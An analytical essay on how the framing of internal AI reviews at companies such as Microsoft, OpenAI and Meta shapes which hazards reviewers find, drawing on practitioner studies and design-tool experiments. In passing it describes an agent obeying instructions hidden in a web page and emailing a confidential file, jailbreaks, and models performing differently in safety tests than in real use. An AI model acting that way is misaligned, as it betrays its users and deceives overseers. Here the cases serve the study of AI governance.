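# How the Framing of Internal AI Reviews Changes Which Hazards Teams Find

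## What internal AI reviews ask, and how the question can differ

In an internal AI review, a company examines an AI system, or a plan for one, before deciding whether to build, release or expand it. Large developers hold many of these reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", where a system could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, health or human rights.

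The framing of a review is the set of instructions reviewers receive, in a form, a policy or a meeting, about what to look for, which categories to use, how much proof to bring and who will read the result. Suppose two employees examine the same chatbot. One has to confirm that it meets the company's privacy policy, and the other has to work out how using it could harm a lonely teenager. They will read different documents, talk to different colleagues and probably list different problems. It is harder than it sounds to establish how much such lists differ and which framing leads reviewers to find more problems.

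### Who takes part, when, and what follows

At Microsoft, product teams assess their own systems with help from "champions", colleagues in the same product group who know the company's responsible AI rules. A central Office of Responsible AI works with them on Sensitive Uses, and an AI Red Team attacks new or high-impact systems to see how they fail. A council of corporate vice presidents, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, sits above all of these groups. One part of *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) covers four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, where the work was divided differently. One looked after the rules for red-teaming, another judged how severe a reported failure was, and others scoped the risks to test or tracked findings through governance, so several people handled a single finding.

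Decisions about the most dangerous capabilities go to senior leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal panel of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the panel reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Some outsiders have also taken part since November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

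Internal AI reviews often happen close to a launch. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) draws on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at one large technology company, who mostly followed their own team's policies and encountered company-wide processes especially around product launches and compliance reviews. Some checks come earlier. In 2025, Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams on capabilities that its formal policy might not yet cover, such as memory and controlling a computer.

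A review can end in a release, a release with conditions, a delay or a refusal. Microsoft first offered Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for its user, through a limited programme in March 2026, and made it generally available in June. Biometric Update reported in 2023, in *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, that Microsoft had refused a Californian police department that wanted live facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras.

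### Harm, hazard, risk and surfacing

Harm is damage to people, groups, property or institutions. This is wider than the usual engineering definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, limits harm to injury to health and damage to property or the environment, which leaves out a group that a hiring system treats unfairly. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a bad outcome, but *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that people dispute which outcomes of AI systems are acceptable. Someone therefore has to decide whose losses count before a review starts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, says that management, regulators or customers may do so, and advises analysts to record any losses they leave out on purpose.

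A hazard is a state of a system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. For example, Copilot Cowork can read a web page in which a stranger has hidden instructions. If the agent is disposed to obey such instructions, that is a hazard, even when nobody has planted any. Harm occurs if the agent emails a confidential file to the stranger. Leveson and Thomas use "hazard" more narrowly, for states that the designers can control, and they separate a hazard from its causes. They would call a vehicle being too close to an obstacle a hazard, and a brake failure a cause. They warn that analysts who start by listing component failures tend to overlook less obvious causes later. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential harms "AI hazards".

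Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Likelihood depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, whether something triggers it, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. Two reviewers can therefore agree that a hazard exists but disagree about the risk. The ISO/IEC guide uses "safe" to mean protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and calls it a misunderstanding to read the word as protected from all hazards. A company can therefore call a system safe in good faith, and the system can later hurt someone through a hazard its reviewers never recognised.

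Surfacing a hazard means naming it in a form that others in the organisation can see and act on. Even a well-described hazard may then sit in a register for a year without being fixed.

### Where a hazard gets lost

A hazard can be lost at four stages: nobody thinks of it, nobody writes it down, nobody passes it on, or nobody acts on it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies, and includes examples of all four. Most of the evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts, which show where hazards get lost but give little idea of how often.

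In the older studies, some practitioners believed that their work raised no such issues, and some developers came across bias in their models "by happenstance". Data annotators, who label the examples a model learns from, can also miss fairness or safety problems because they often lack the training to spot them.

People think of some other hazards but don't record them. Some teams began their fairness assessments in "water cooler conversations". In a field study by Passi and Jackson, summarised by Deng and colleagues, a team kept poor notes on how it chose its data features and metrics, which later made its evaluation results ambiguous. Record-keeping is better in more recent studies, and good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets.

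People need a reporting channel and a shared vocabulary to pass a concern on. Annotators who notice a biased guideline have few ways to report it, partly because their contact with the AI team goes through vendors. Engineers who have run a fairness audit often have no training in explaining the results to designers, managers or compliance staff.

One well-known hazard is that reviewers often work to timelines and budgets set by product teams, and leaders push back when responsible AI work costs money or delays a launch.

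Anyone who judges a review by its records should distinguish between these stages. A short list of hazards may mean that the system is harmless, or that reviewers thought of many hazards but left them out because the form had no place for them. Better prompts help people think of more hazards, but they don't help an annotator who has nobody to report them to.

### The parts of a framing

The question a review asks is the most visible part of its framing. According to Deng and colleagues, Metcalf and colleagues reported in 2019 that some companies told practitioners to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful biases. A team with that instruction has reason to think about problems that could make headlines, and may overlook ones that might never do so, such as a system that gives worse answers to speakers of one dialect.

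Reviewers also receive categories. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A capability joins the list only if the risk meets five criteria:

- someone can describe a causal path to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
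- existing tools could not already bring it about in the same way without frontier AI;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Each criterion excludes some hazards. The measurement requirement rules out dangers that nobody has yet built a test for, and the last criterion rules out damage that is both slow to build and still repairable. OpenAI studies some of the excluded hazards under "research categories", including a model's tendency to perform differently in safety tests than in real use, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. But only tracked categories have capability thresholds that the company must check at each covered release.

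What reviewers can examine depends on when they do the review. Before anyone has built the system, they can only imagine how it will be used. Shortly before launch they can test it, but changes are harder to make, and it is too late to prevent problems during training. OpenAI encountered this problem in the summer of 2026, after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It extended monitoring to all such runs for models above a certain capability. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

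Participants bring their own expertise to the list of hazards. Two of Microsoft's published cases went through the same Sensitive Use process. For Copilot Cowork, the reviewers worked with the AI Red Team and named jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules), planted instructions, harmful content and unreliable results. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI and named weak sources and missing context, such as when a user asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. The cases suggest that security testers tend to think of attackers, while a health team thinks of what patients forget to say. However, the products also differ, and these are the company's own accounts of only two cases.

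The audience for a report can also affect which hazards it covers. OpenAI uses partly different lists of hazards for lawmakers and for its own release decisions. Its Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices relate to legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the three tracked categories of the 2025 framework.

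The last difference is the burden of proof, which is whether reviewers must show that a system is dangerous or its developers must show that it is safe. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, puts the burden on the developers. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model then in development, and that doubt was enough for it to require its strictest security for work on Astra. It did not conclude that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. If the rule had required proof of danger first, the stricter measures could have waited more than three weeks. But OpenAI reverses the burden for anyone who wants to add a tracked category, who must show a plausible path to severe harm and a way to measure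 it.

### Compliance or design, checklist or open question

A compliance-oriented review tests whether a system meets an existing law, policy or standard. A design-oriented review usually comes earlier and examines who will use or be affected by the system and what could go wrong for them. Either kind of review can use a checklist or start without one.

| | Fixed list | Open question |
|---|---|---|
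| **Compliance-oriented** | Does this launch meet each requirement that applies to it? | Which foreseeable uses have we not designed or tested for? |
| **Design-oriented** | Could this agent misuse a tool, gain extra permissions or act on a poisoned memory? | Who could this system hurt, and how? |

Microsoft asks a version of the open compliance question. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD describes a mandatory classification of uses and an impact assessment that guides teams in thinking through "unsupported" uses, which takes more than ticking a box. The design question with a fixed list resembles Microsoft's method for examining agents, which gives engineers named threats to look for.

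A standard can call for either a check against set requirements or an open search for hazards. ISO/IEC tell the drafters of a standard to decide who will assess the risk. The drafting committee can assess specific, known hazards itself, and manufacturers then show that their products conform. Or it can leave manufacturers to identify the hazards of their own products, in which case complying requires an open search. When someone reports that "compliance" missed a hazard, it helps to know which kind of standard the reviewers used.

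### What a fair comparison would need

To test whether framing changes how many hazards reviewers find, or which ones, a researcher would give comparable groups of reviewers, preferably assigned at random, the same system to review and change only the instructions. Every group would have the same documents, the same amount of time and the same readers for its report.

The researcher would then count the kinds of hazard as well as the total. Suppose chatbot reviewers given the privacy brief identify thirty hazards, twenty-six of them about leaked data, while those given the teenager brief identify eighteen, spread over dependence, self-harm, fraud and privacy. The privacy brief yields the longer list, but a company that already has a good privacy team would learn more from the shorter one. Whoever merges the duplicates and sorts the hazards into kinds should not know which group identified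 each hazard.

Companies seldom work this way, and controlled experiments are rare in the research on practitioners. Microsoft has two review routes. In the general route, employees answer a few factual questions and software assigns them a matching set of requirements. In the Sensitive Use route, any of three kinds of serious impact brings in the Office of Responsible AI. These criteria determine both which question reviewers ask and which systems they see, so comparing the routes would not isolate the effect of the question. If Sensitive Use reviewers named more hazards per system, the reason could be their question, their experience, the time they had, or the greater danger of the systems they see. Their authority could also matter, because colleagues may speak differently to a reviewer who can delay a launch.

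Comparing one company before and after a rule change has the same problem. In August 2026 OpenAI widened its monitoring, applied more of its checks during training and demanded stronger evidence that its models behave as intended, all within weeks. Its staffing may also have changed at the same time. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had divided its preparedness work among existing teams, though OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. Outside assessors arrived in November. If OpenAI's reviewers found more hazards in December than in June, nobody could attribute the increase to the new standard of evidence alone.

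A company can better isolate the effect of framing by splitting one system's reviewers into two groups, giving each a different brief, and collecting both lists of hazards before the groups talk to each other.

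## Reviewing for compliance: what is found and what drops out

A compliance review begins with an existing rule, which reviewers turn into questions that a product team can answer. Suppose a company builds a tool that matches job seekers with vacancies, and company policy requires the tool to delete personal data when a customer leaves. A compliance specialist might ask which personal data the tool stores, when it deletes them, and whether the backups follow the same schedule. The team answers with evidence, such as a data map, a retention setting or a test log. If the backups keep everything for another year, the reviewer records a gap, gives someone a deadline to close it and decides whether the launch has to wait. Someone with the authority to approve the launch then signs off.

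Software already does some of this work. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know If We’re Doing Good*, interviewed 35 practitioners who work on consumer AI products. Some described tools that flag privacy violations when engineers submit code, or pop-up questions about whether a query involves user data. People handle the later stages. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found that companies with mature processes typically had several checkpoints before a release, with named people to approve each one. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers insisted on essential changes before the release and gave lower priority to changes that would take longer.

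The job-matching tool might also use applicants' postcodes. A technical lead in Lee and colleagues' study pointed out that a postcode can stand in for race, because people of one race often live in the same neighbourhood. None of the three questions about deletion covers this. A reviewer might still notice it, but only by going beyond the assigned task, and the form might have no place to record it. An anti-discrimination rule would add the missing question. What the review finds therefore depends heavily on which hazards the people who wrote its rules had in mind.

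### Meta's automated questionnaire

The US Federal Trade Commission has overseen how Meta handles personal data since a 2012 agreement, which made privacy reviews compulsory, according to current and former employees who spoke to NPR. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents about a new review process. Previously, human risk assessors had to approve an update before a product team could send it to users. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists risk areas and requirements. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements before launch. According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. People would still review some projects, including ones with new risks, but the product team would decide when to request a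 human review.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed parts of this account in an interview with the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association (*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision but said that people still make the risk decisions. The software applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as data-deletion rules that a new product goes through before a final human review. An issue goes to a person if the software flags it or the rules don't address it.

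On either account, someone or something has to recognise that a risk is new. A product team that doesn't recognise it has no reason to ask for a manual review, and the software can pass it on only if a questionnaire answer hints at it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company mainly judges them on other things. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, thought automated flagging could cut duplicated work, as long as people checked it. Meta said it automates only low-risk decisions and audits them, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

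Meta has since gone further, reportedly cutting more than 100 privacy and risk jobs in October 2025. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes an internal memo, obtained by Business Insider, in which Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for product, said the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process. In March 2026, Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* announced that its Privacy Review was becoming a company-wide Risk Review "with AI at its core". Meta claimed that the programme identifies risks earlier, applies safeguards more consistently and monitors products continuously.

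The claim about consistency is plausible, since software can give every team the same questions and apply the same rule to the same answer. But a company can become more consistent about known hazards without getting better at finding unfamiliar ones. To test for this, Meta could ask experienced reviewers to examine a random sample of the cases decided automatically, without seeing the decisions, and count the hazards the questionnaire missed.

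### Regulation, product quality and crisis

Ahlawat and colleagues studied how staff get companies to act on ethical concerns. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell mainly to businesses. The researchers excluded legal and policy teams, so the accounts come from people who had to persuade product teams.

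Of the three ways participants justified their work, citing regulation was the most effective. Privacy and civil rights laws, including some not yet passed, led companies to fund whole teams to document models or make ad delivery fairer. Regulation gives a product manager a clear reason to act, because breaking the law can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

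Staff also presented ethics as product quality. A language model that invents facts or insults people is a worse product, so fixing it should bring in more customers. Some participants used this argument tactically, to avoid disputes about values. Others sincerely believed that an ethical product was one that worked consistently for each user.

The third justification was crisis. During elections, public unrest or a scandal in the press, companies gave ethics staff far more freedom to change products. The freedom was temporary, but some of the changes lasted. For example, one engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content during high-risk periods grew into a broader project.

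### What lost support

Hazards that fitted none of these justifications rarely got attention. As some teams moved their goals towards legal compliance, they had fewer resources for explainability (showing people why a system produced a result) and user agency (the control people have over what a system does to them). A participant who had worked on explainability said the team was now doing the right thing for the business and for compliance, but not for the people who would use the product.

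Work on harms to small groups was also hard to justify, because product managers tend to count the users a change would affect. One engineer wanted to improve local community content so that people could take part in civic life, but the product team resisted because the content was too small a part of the platform to affect its main targets. A product manager working on fairness said that if a fix would hurt the product significantly and there was no legal risk in the near future, there was "virtually no way" to get the work started.

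Efforts to reduce a company's risk can cause harm. One participant described decisions to block or change outputs that contained certain identity terms. This lowers the chance of an offensive answer that embarrasses the company, but it can also leave the groups those terms describe out of the system's outputs. A reviewer who checks only for offensive outputs would count the change as an improvement.

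Some of these hazards probably never reached a review. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to refuse, and concentrated on risks with clear legal or reputational consequences. However, the study can't separate the effect of a compliance framing from that of scarce money. Several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews, and a team that is losing staff would have to drop some work under any framing.

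*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), a study of organisations with a stronger social purpose, suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Their earlier work had found several outlooks among people in this field. Those with a compliance outlook treat trafficking as a liability to manage, while those with a humanitarian outlook treat it as a harm from which people need protection. If a tool flags a supplier that may be using forced labour, a compliance team could reasonably advise its company to drop the supplier, and might not ask what happens to the workers afterwards. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that institutions and professions shape which issues people recognise as ethical problems. Their participants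 worked on different systems in different jobs, though, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the compliance outlook.

### Hazards that staff found but could not fix

Many hazards dropped out after staff had identified them. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over mitigating them. Measuring a problem can leave a product team's other goals unaffected, whereas fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature.

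An applied scientist joined the preparations for a major launch at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The team was told that they had three months, that it didn't matter what they found, and that they should do their best. In another case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team thought the affected feature was too exciting to lose, so they kept it and accepted the more cautious advice elsewhere in the system. Participants who worked on generative AI at different companies said that staff had known before release about some of the problems that later dominated the news.

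An incident after release doesn't prove that reviewers missed the hazard, because managers may have known about it and released the product anyway. To find out which happened, an outsider would need the record of decisions as well as the list of hazards. Many participants didn't want the authority to make release decisions. They saw their job as giving product teams accurate information, and thought product managers should make the final trade-offs.

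### Privacy, where the rules are oldest

Privacy is a useful test of compliance reviews because companies have had detailed privacy laws to follow for years. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 participants from 25 companies. Each interview began with a specific consumer AI product. The researchers then asked how the participant defined privacy for that product, what encouraged or discouraged privacy work, and which tools people used. They sorted participants' concerns into legal scholar Daniel Solove's list of privacy harms.

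| Concern | What it means | Participants who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | Personal data leak or reach people who should not have them | 14 |
| Identification | Someone can link data to a particular person | 10 |
| Exclusion | People don't know how a company uses their data, or have no say in it | 4 |
| Surveillance | A system watches or records what people do | 3 |
| Secondary use | A company uses data for a new purpose without consent | 2 |

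Data security came up most often, and companies can readily turn it into rules about storage and access. Participants did not mention several hazards that AI creates or makes worse. For example, an attacker may be able to reconstruct personal data from a model trained on it. When a company adapts an existing model for a new product, the people whose data went into the original may never have agreed to the new use.

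The participants may still have known about these hazards. The researchers deliberately avoided suggesting AI-specific threats, and they note that people might have answered differently if prompted. They suggest that either participants were unaware of the threats or their companies' privacy procedures were too generic to bring them up. The omission is more striking because the researchers recruited only people with experience of privacy work, who probably knew more about privacy than most of their colleagues.

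Compliance was the most common reason participants gave for doing privacy work. Nineteen named it, compared with nine who named business interests and five who named social responsibility. But six said that rigid requirements also discouraged them from going further. A lead designer who raised privacy concerns in product meetings met resistance because the product was already "compliant". These are counts of participants who brought up a theme in an open conversation, so they don't show how common each experience is in the industry.

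Some teams also reused old approvals. A data scientist who worked on recommendations said the team seldom discussed privacy because most of its work built on earlier work of the same type, but a new kind of AI feature meant reopening every discussion. Reusing approvals saves time when the new product carries the same risks. But Lee and colleagues warn that even a derivative product can use people's data for a purpose they never agreed to.

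Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 European developers between June and August 2024. They first asked an open question about privacy risks in AI, then showed participants five categories of risk to rank by urgency. The developers showed little agreement on the ranking, despite working under stricter data protection law. They concentrated on how companies manage data, on models that memorise and leak their training data, and on harmful applications such as deepfakes. They knew about many protective techniques, but few had adopted any beyond basic ones such as anonymisation. Some said that unclear regulation left them unprepared for future risks.

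Klymenko and colleagues' European participants discussed leaks from models, which Lee and colleagues' participants had not brought up. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to European law. Klymenko and colleagues interviewed only technical staff, asked about general-purpose AI and supplied a list of risks. Lee and colleagues included designers and product managers, covered many kinds of consumer product and supplied no list. The list alone might explain the difference. Both studies found that strong privacy rules leave many practitioners unsure what to do about AI in particular.

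### Symbolic compliance

Deng and colleagues found similar patterns across 161 studies of responsible AI work, including Lee and colleagues' interviews. Practitioners often used existing or expected regulation to persuade their companies to pay for the work. Studies of European practitioners consistently reported greater awareness of responsible AI, which participants often attributed to EU data protection law. Privacy also ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns. Practitioners seem to focus most on the hazards that laws already cover, although surveys and interviews can't prove that the laws are the cause.

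Paying attention to a hazard does not always protect people from it. In studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws apply, organisations often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely gave teams systematic support or staff with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the documents, committees and reviews that a regulator expects without materially changing its practices or its risks.

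The idea comes from Lauren Edelman's research on employers' responses to US anti-discrimination law, which Ahlawat and colleagues summarise. The law didn't define discrimination precisely, so employers worked out for themselves what compliance meant, and some of the structures they created were largely ceremonial. Ari Waldman later described the same process in privacy. For example, EU law lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but barely describes what those are, so the company's lawyers and consultants can argue for a convenient definition. Courts can then reinforce the company's interpretation. In Waldman's account, judges first mention a company's privacy procedures, later treat them as relevant to whether it complied, and may finally accept them as compliance.

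An AI company could end up the same way, with a review that has a form, a committee and a signature but never changes a product. Deng and colleagues say only that this may already be happening. A signed form doesn't show whether a review changed anything, because careful and careless companies can produce the same form. Better evidence would be how often reviews delayed, altered or stopped a release, and whether managers fixed the problems that reviewers recorded.

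Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most examined older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues say that generative AI remains understudied, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Many practitioners report that compliance narrows their work, but the studies don't show how many hazards teams miss as a result, or whether compliance has the same effect at the companies that build the most capable models.

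### What compliance secures

Ahlawat and colleagues' participants could seldom choose between a compliance review and the thorough, open search for hazards that critics tend to compare it with. Where no law or company policy required a review, the product teams that let ethics staff in were often those whose members already cared about ethics or fairness and had time to spare. The least interested teams could decline. A compulsory review also reaches those teams, which may well need it most.

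A compliance requirement can also change how teams work before the review begins. At some companies, release reviews were optional at first, and one participant recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get people to come. The reviews later became compulsory with support from leadership. Where product teams expected a review, they had to think about possible harms in advance. The requirement can therefore encourage some of the early thinking that its critics want.

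Requirements also help staff handle known harms consistently across a company. Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics teams that built fairness and toxicity measures into the software that engineers use to compare versions of a product. Engineers then saw a change's effects on fairness and on the business side by side, without requesting a separate test. At one global company with hundreds of possible user groups to compare, the team brainstormed summary measures, such as how much performance varies between groups and which groups are outliers. Such measures could bring a small group to someone's attention even if no manager had thought to ask about it. They would not make anyone fix the problem, as one participant said of a fairness measure elsewhere in the study.

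The case for compliance reviews is therefore strongest for harms that a company already understands and can test for. A company that replaced these reviews with open discussion would risk losing the budget, legal authority and routine tests that come with them. It would make more sense to keep them and add another kind of review for hazards that no rule covers yet.

### Whether better templates would help

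Some evidence suggests that the trouble lies in badly written forms rather than in compliance itself. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that tools, policies and guidelines were too abstract for daily work. Many existing tools deal mainly with a model's outputs and too little with earlier decisions, such as which problem to solve and which data to use. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study asked for guidance specific to AI and to their own products.

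At Nokia Bell Labs, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) derived guidelines for AI teams from regulations, and Bogucka and colleagues (2024) designed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists. According to Deng and colleagues, people who assessed the template praised it for matching the requirements of the EU AI Act and fitting into teams' existing development process. It also gave technical and non-technical staff something to discuss together.

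A template like this could well help teams find more hazards. If Lee and colleagues' participants had used a form with a question about whether an attacker could reconstruct the training data, some would probably have mentioned that risk. But the praise that Deng and colleagues report is for the template's usability and fit with the law, which doesn't show whether teams using it find more hazards, or different ones, than teams using an ordinary form.

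Who writes the template also matters. A template built from regulations will tend to miss the same hazards they do. Developers and compliance specialists can make it clearer and more practical, but they may not know what a rejected job applicant or a sex worker misidentified by an anti-trafficking tool would want to ask. Even a good list can encourage people to stop early. One of Lee and colleagues' participants wanted a document that would show whether the team had met the company's minimum privacy standards. That would be useful, but it would give a colleague who already thinks the product is "compliant" another reason to end the discussion. The tool in *Privy* (2025) instead helps people with little privacy expertise imagine risks in a product that doesn't exist yet.

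A template can't give the person who fills it in the power to delay a launch, but it can make a refusal to act visible. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs, record their reasons for choosing a mitigation and show how they acted on the risks they identified. A company could ask for the same information on its own form, and add a space for hazards that match no requirement and another for the name of whoever decided to leave a hazard unfixed. Someone reviewing the job-matching tool could then write down the problem with postcodes, and a named manager would have to answer it before the launch.

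## Reviewing at the design stage: what teams find by imagining use

A design review can begin before anyone has trained a model. Suppose a company is thinking of selling software that flags abusive comments on social media. Its team first describes that intended use in plain words, then lists everyone the software could affect, including people who never use it, such as someone whose harmless comment it flags by mistake.

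Next, the team imagines what else people might do with the product. In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked Google employees to do this for a similar classifier, and some of them had software that suggested possible uses. One suggestion was that human resources departments could use it to screen job applicants. A participant reasoned that the classifier would misjudge people from under-represented groups more often, so an employer that relied on it would reject more of them. Another suggestion, that hate groups could use it to find recruits, led a different participant to think of death threats against moderators from groups that felt censored. Only the hiring harm depends on the classifier making mistakes. A hate group could misuse an accurate classifier, and moderators could receive threats for removing the right posts.

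Finally, the team changes the concept or drops it. Participants suggested letting people appeal when the classifier removed their posts, and having a person check each removal. One said they would reconsider whether to keep developing the feature. Ruling out hiring as a use costs a company little at this stage, but would cost much more once a recruitment firm had signed a contract.

Few people seem to consider harms without being asked to. While designing their tool, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for language models. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without that expertise said so.

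### How it happens inside a large company

In practice, the work is less orderly. Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Responsible AI*, interviewed 15 user-experience practitioners, who design products and study how people use them, and eight experts in responsible AI, all at the large technology company where the researchers worked. Looking for harms was part of the experts' jobs, while the user-experience practitioners had taken on some of that work without a formal duty to do it.

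Some practitioners made room for responsible AI in design sprints, in which a team spends a few days developing ideas and trying out prototypes. The brief for one sprint told participants to think about responsibility for every idea they came up with. A practitioner who organised a sprint invited colleagues to give a short talk on responsible AI at the start, so that designers and engineers would have it in mind while they worked.

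Another practitioner's team had not responded to concerns about an idea, so the practitioner wrote fake newspaper headlines about how it could go wrong. The team dropped the idea. This is one person's account of one case, but it shows that a design review can end a project without anyone citing a rule.

Practitioners also found hazards by watching people use prototypes. One learned that some users thought a person was looking at what they sent and replying very quickly. Users who believe that might trust a wrong answer too much, and testing only the model's answers would not reveal the problem. Another practitioner's team found that a chatbot did not behave as users expected, and replaced the chatbot's polished interface with one that looked like an old text terminal.

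User tests have limits too. A practitioner who worked on a health tool said that study participants don't feel the anxiety of someone who is really ill and searching for information. One team had only two and a half days before outsiders tried its prototype, and if the model produced something harmful, all the team could do was blank the screen.

The practitioners often joined projects that had already begun, when earlier decisions were hard to reverse. A design review can therefore come too late to influence the choice of what to build. The interviews took place in 2022 and record what people at one company said they did. They don't show how often such reviews happened, or which hazards other teams missed.

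### Three experiments with design tools

Researchers have tested whether these exercises help people find more hazards by giving practitioners a product to examine and varying the help they received.

Farsight runs beside the screen where someone writes a prompt. It shows news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the person can edit or delete. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 42 Google employees to use Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined Microsoft's published harm-modelling exercise with a list of 20 kinds of harm. Twenty-eight of them then tried a second aid for comparison.

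*AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers hand plans over to less technical colleagues. In the tool, a developer describes each stage of development in a separate block. A product manager and a designer then review the blocks independently, guided by questions about each one, such as how the training process might go wrong. The full version adds personas, imaginary people whose likely concerns GPT-4 writes out. Each of the six three-person teams used the full version, a version without personas, and a shared document containing Microsoft's exercise, in varying order and on different products.

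*Privy* covers only privacy. Its users describe a product, its uses and the data it needs, then work out which of 12 types of privacy risk the product could create. Twenty-four practitioners who were not privacy experts tested it. Half received suggestions from GPT-4.1, and half followed the same steps in a static template.

| Tool | Compared with | More harms? | Different harms? | More serious harms? |
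|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Existing guide | Yes, about four more per person | Yes, more indirect and knock-on harms | Unclear, because raters disagreed |
| AI LEGO | Shared document | Yes: 5.6 per reviewer with personas and 3.7 without, against 1.9 | Rated likelier to occur | No significant difference |
| Privy with AI | Privy as a template | Not testable, because everyone named three | Rated more relevant to the product | Yes: 5.46 against 4.49 on a six-point scale |

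Farsight's four extra harms include some that the software wrote and the participant merely accepted. A better measure of what people had learned is how many harms they listed without help before and after using an aid. The first test was about software that shortens emails, and the second was about software that summarises articles. Farsight users listed 2.4 more harms the second time and Farsight Lite users listed 3.0 more, while the number barely changed for users of the guide. However, Wang and colleagues tested each group's change separately and did not test whether the groups differed. Participants also took the second test straight after using the aid, so the effect might not last.

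The participants also changed what they looked for. At first, most started from ways the software could fail, such as a wrong summary or insecure storage, much as engineers list how each part can fail in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). After using any of the three aids, more participants started from who would use the product and in what situation. One described moving away from "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective" and towards the people affected.

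Farsight had the largest effect on whether participants considered people who never use the product, or harms that lead to other harms. But the plain guide also changed where participants started, and did slightly more than Farsight Lite to make them consider high-stakes uses. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing framings. It suggests that a company can use a document to change what its reviewers look for, although groups of 14 are too small to rank the aids with confidence.

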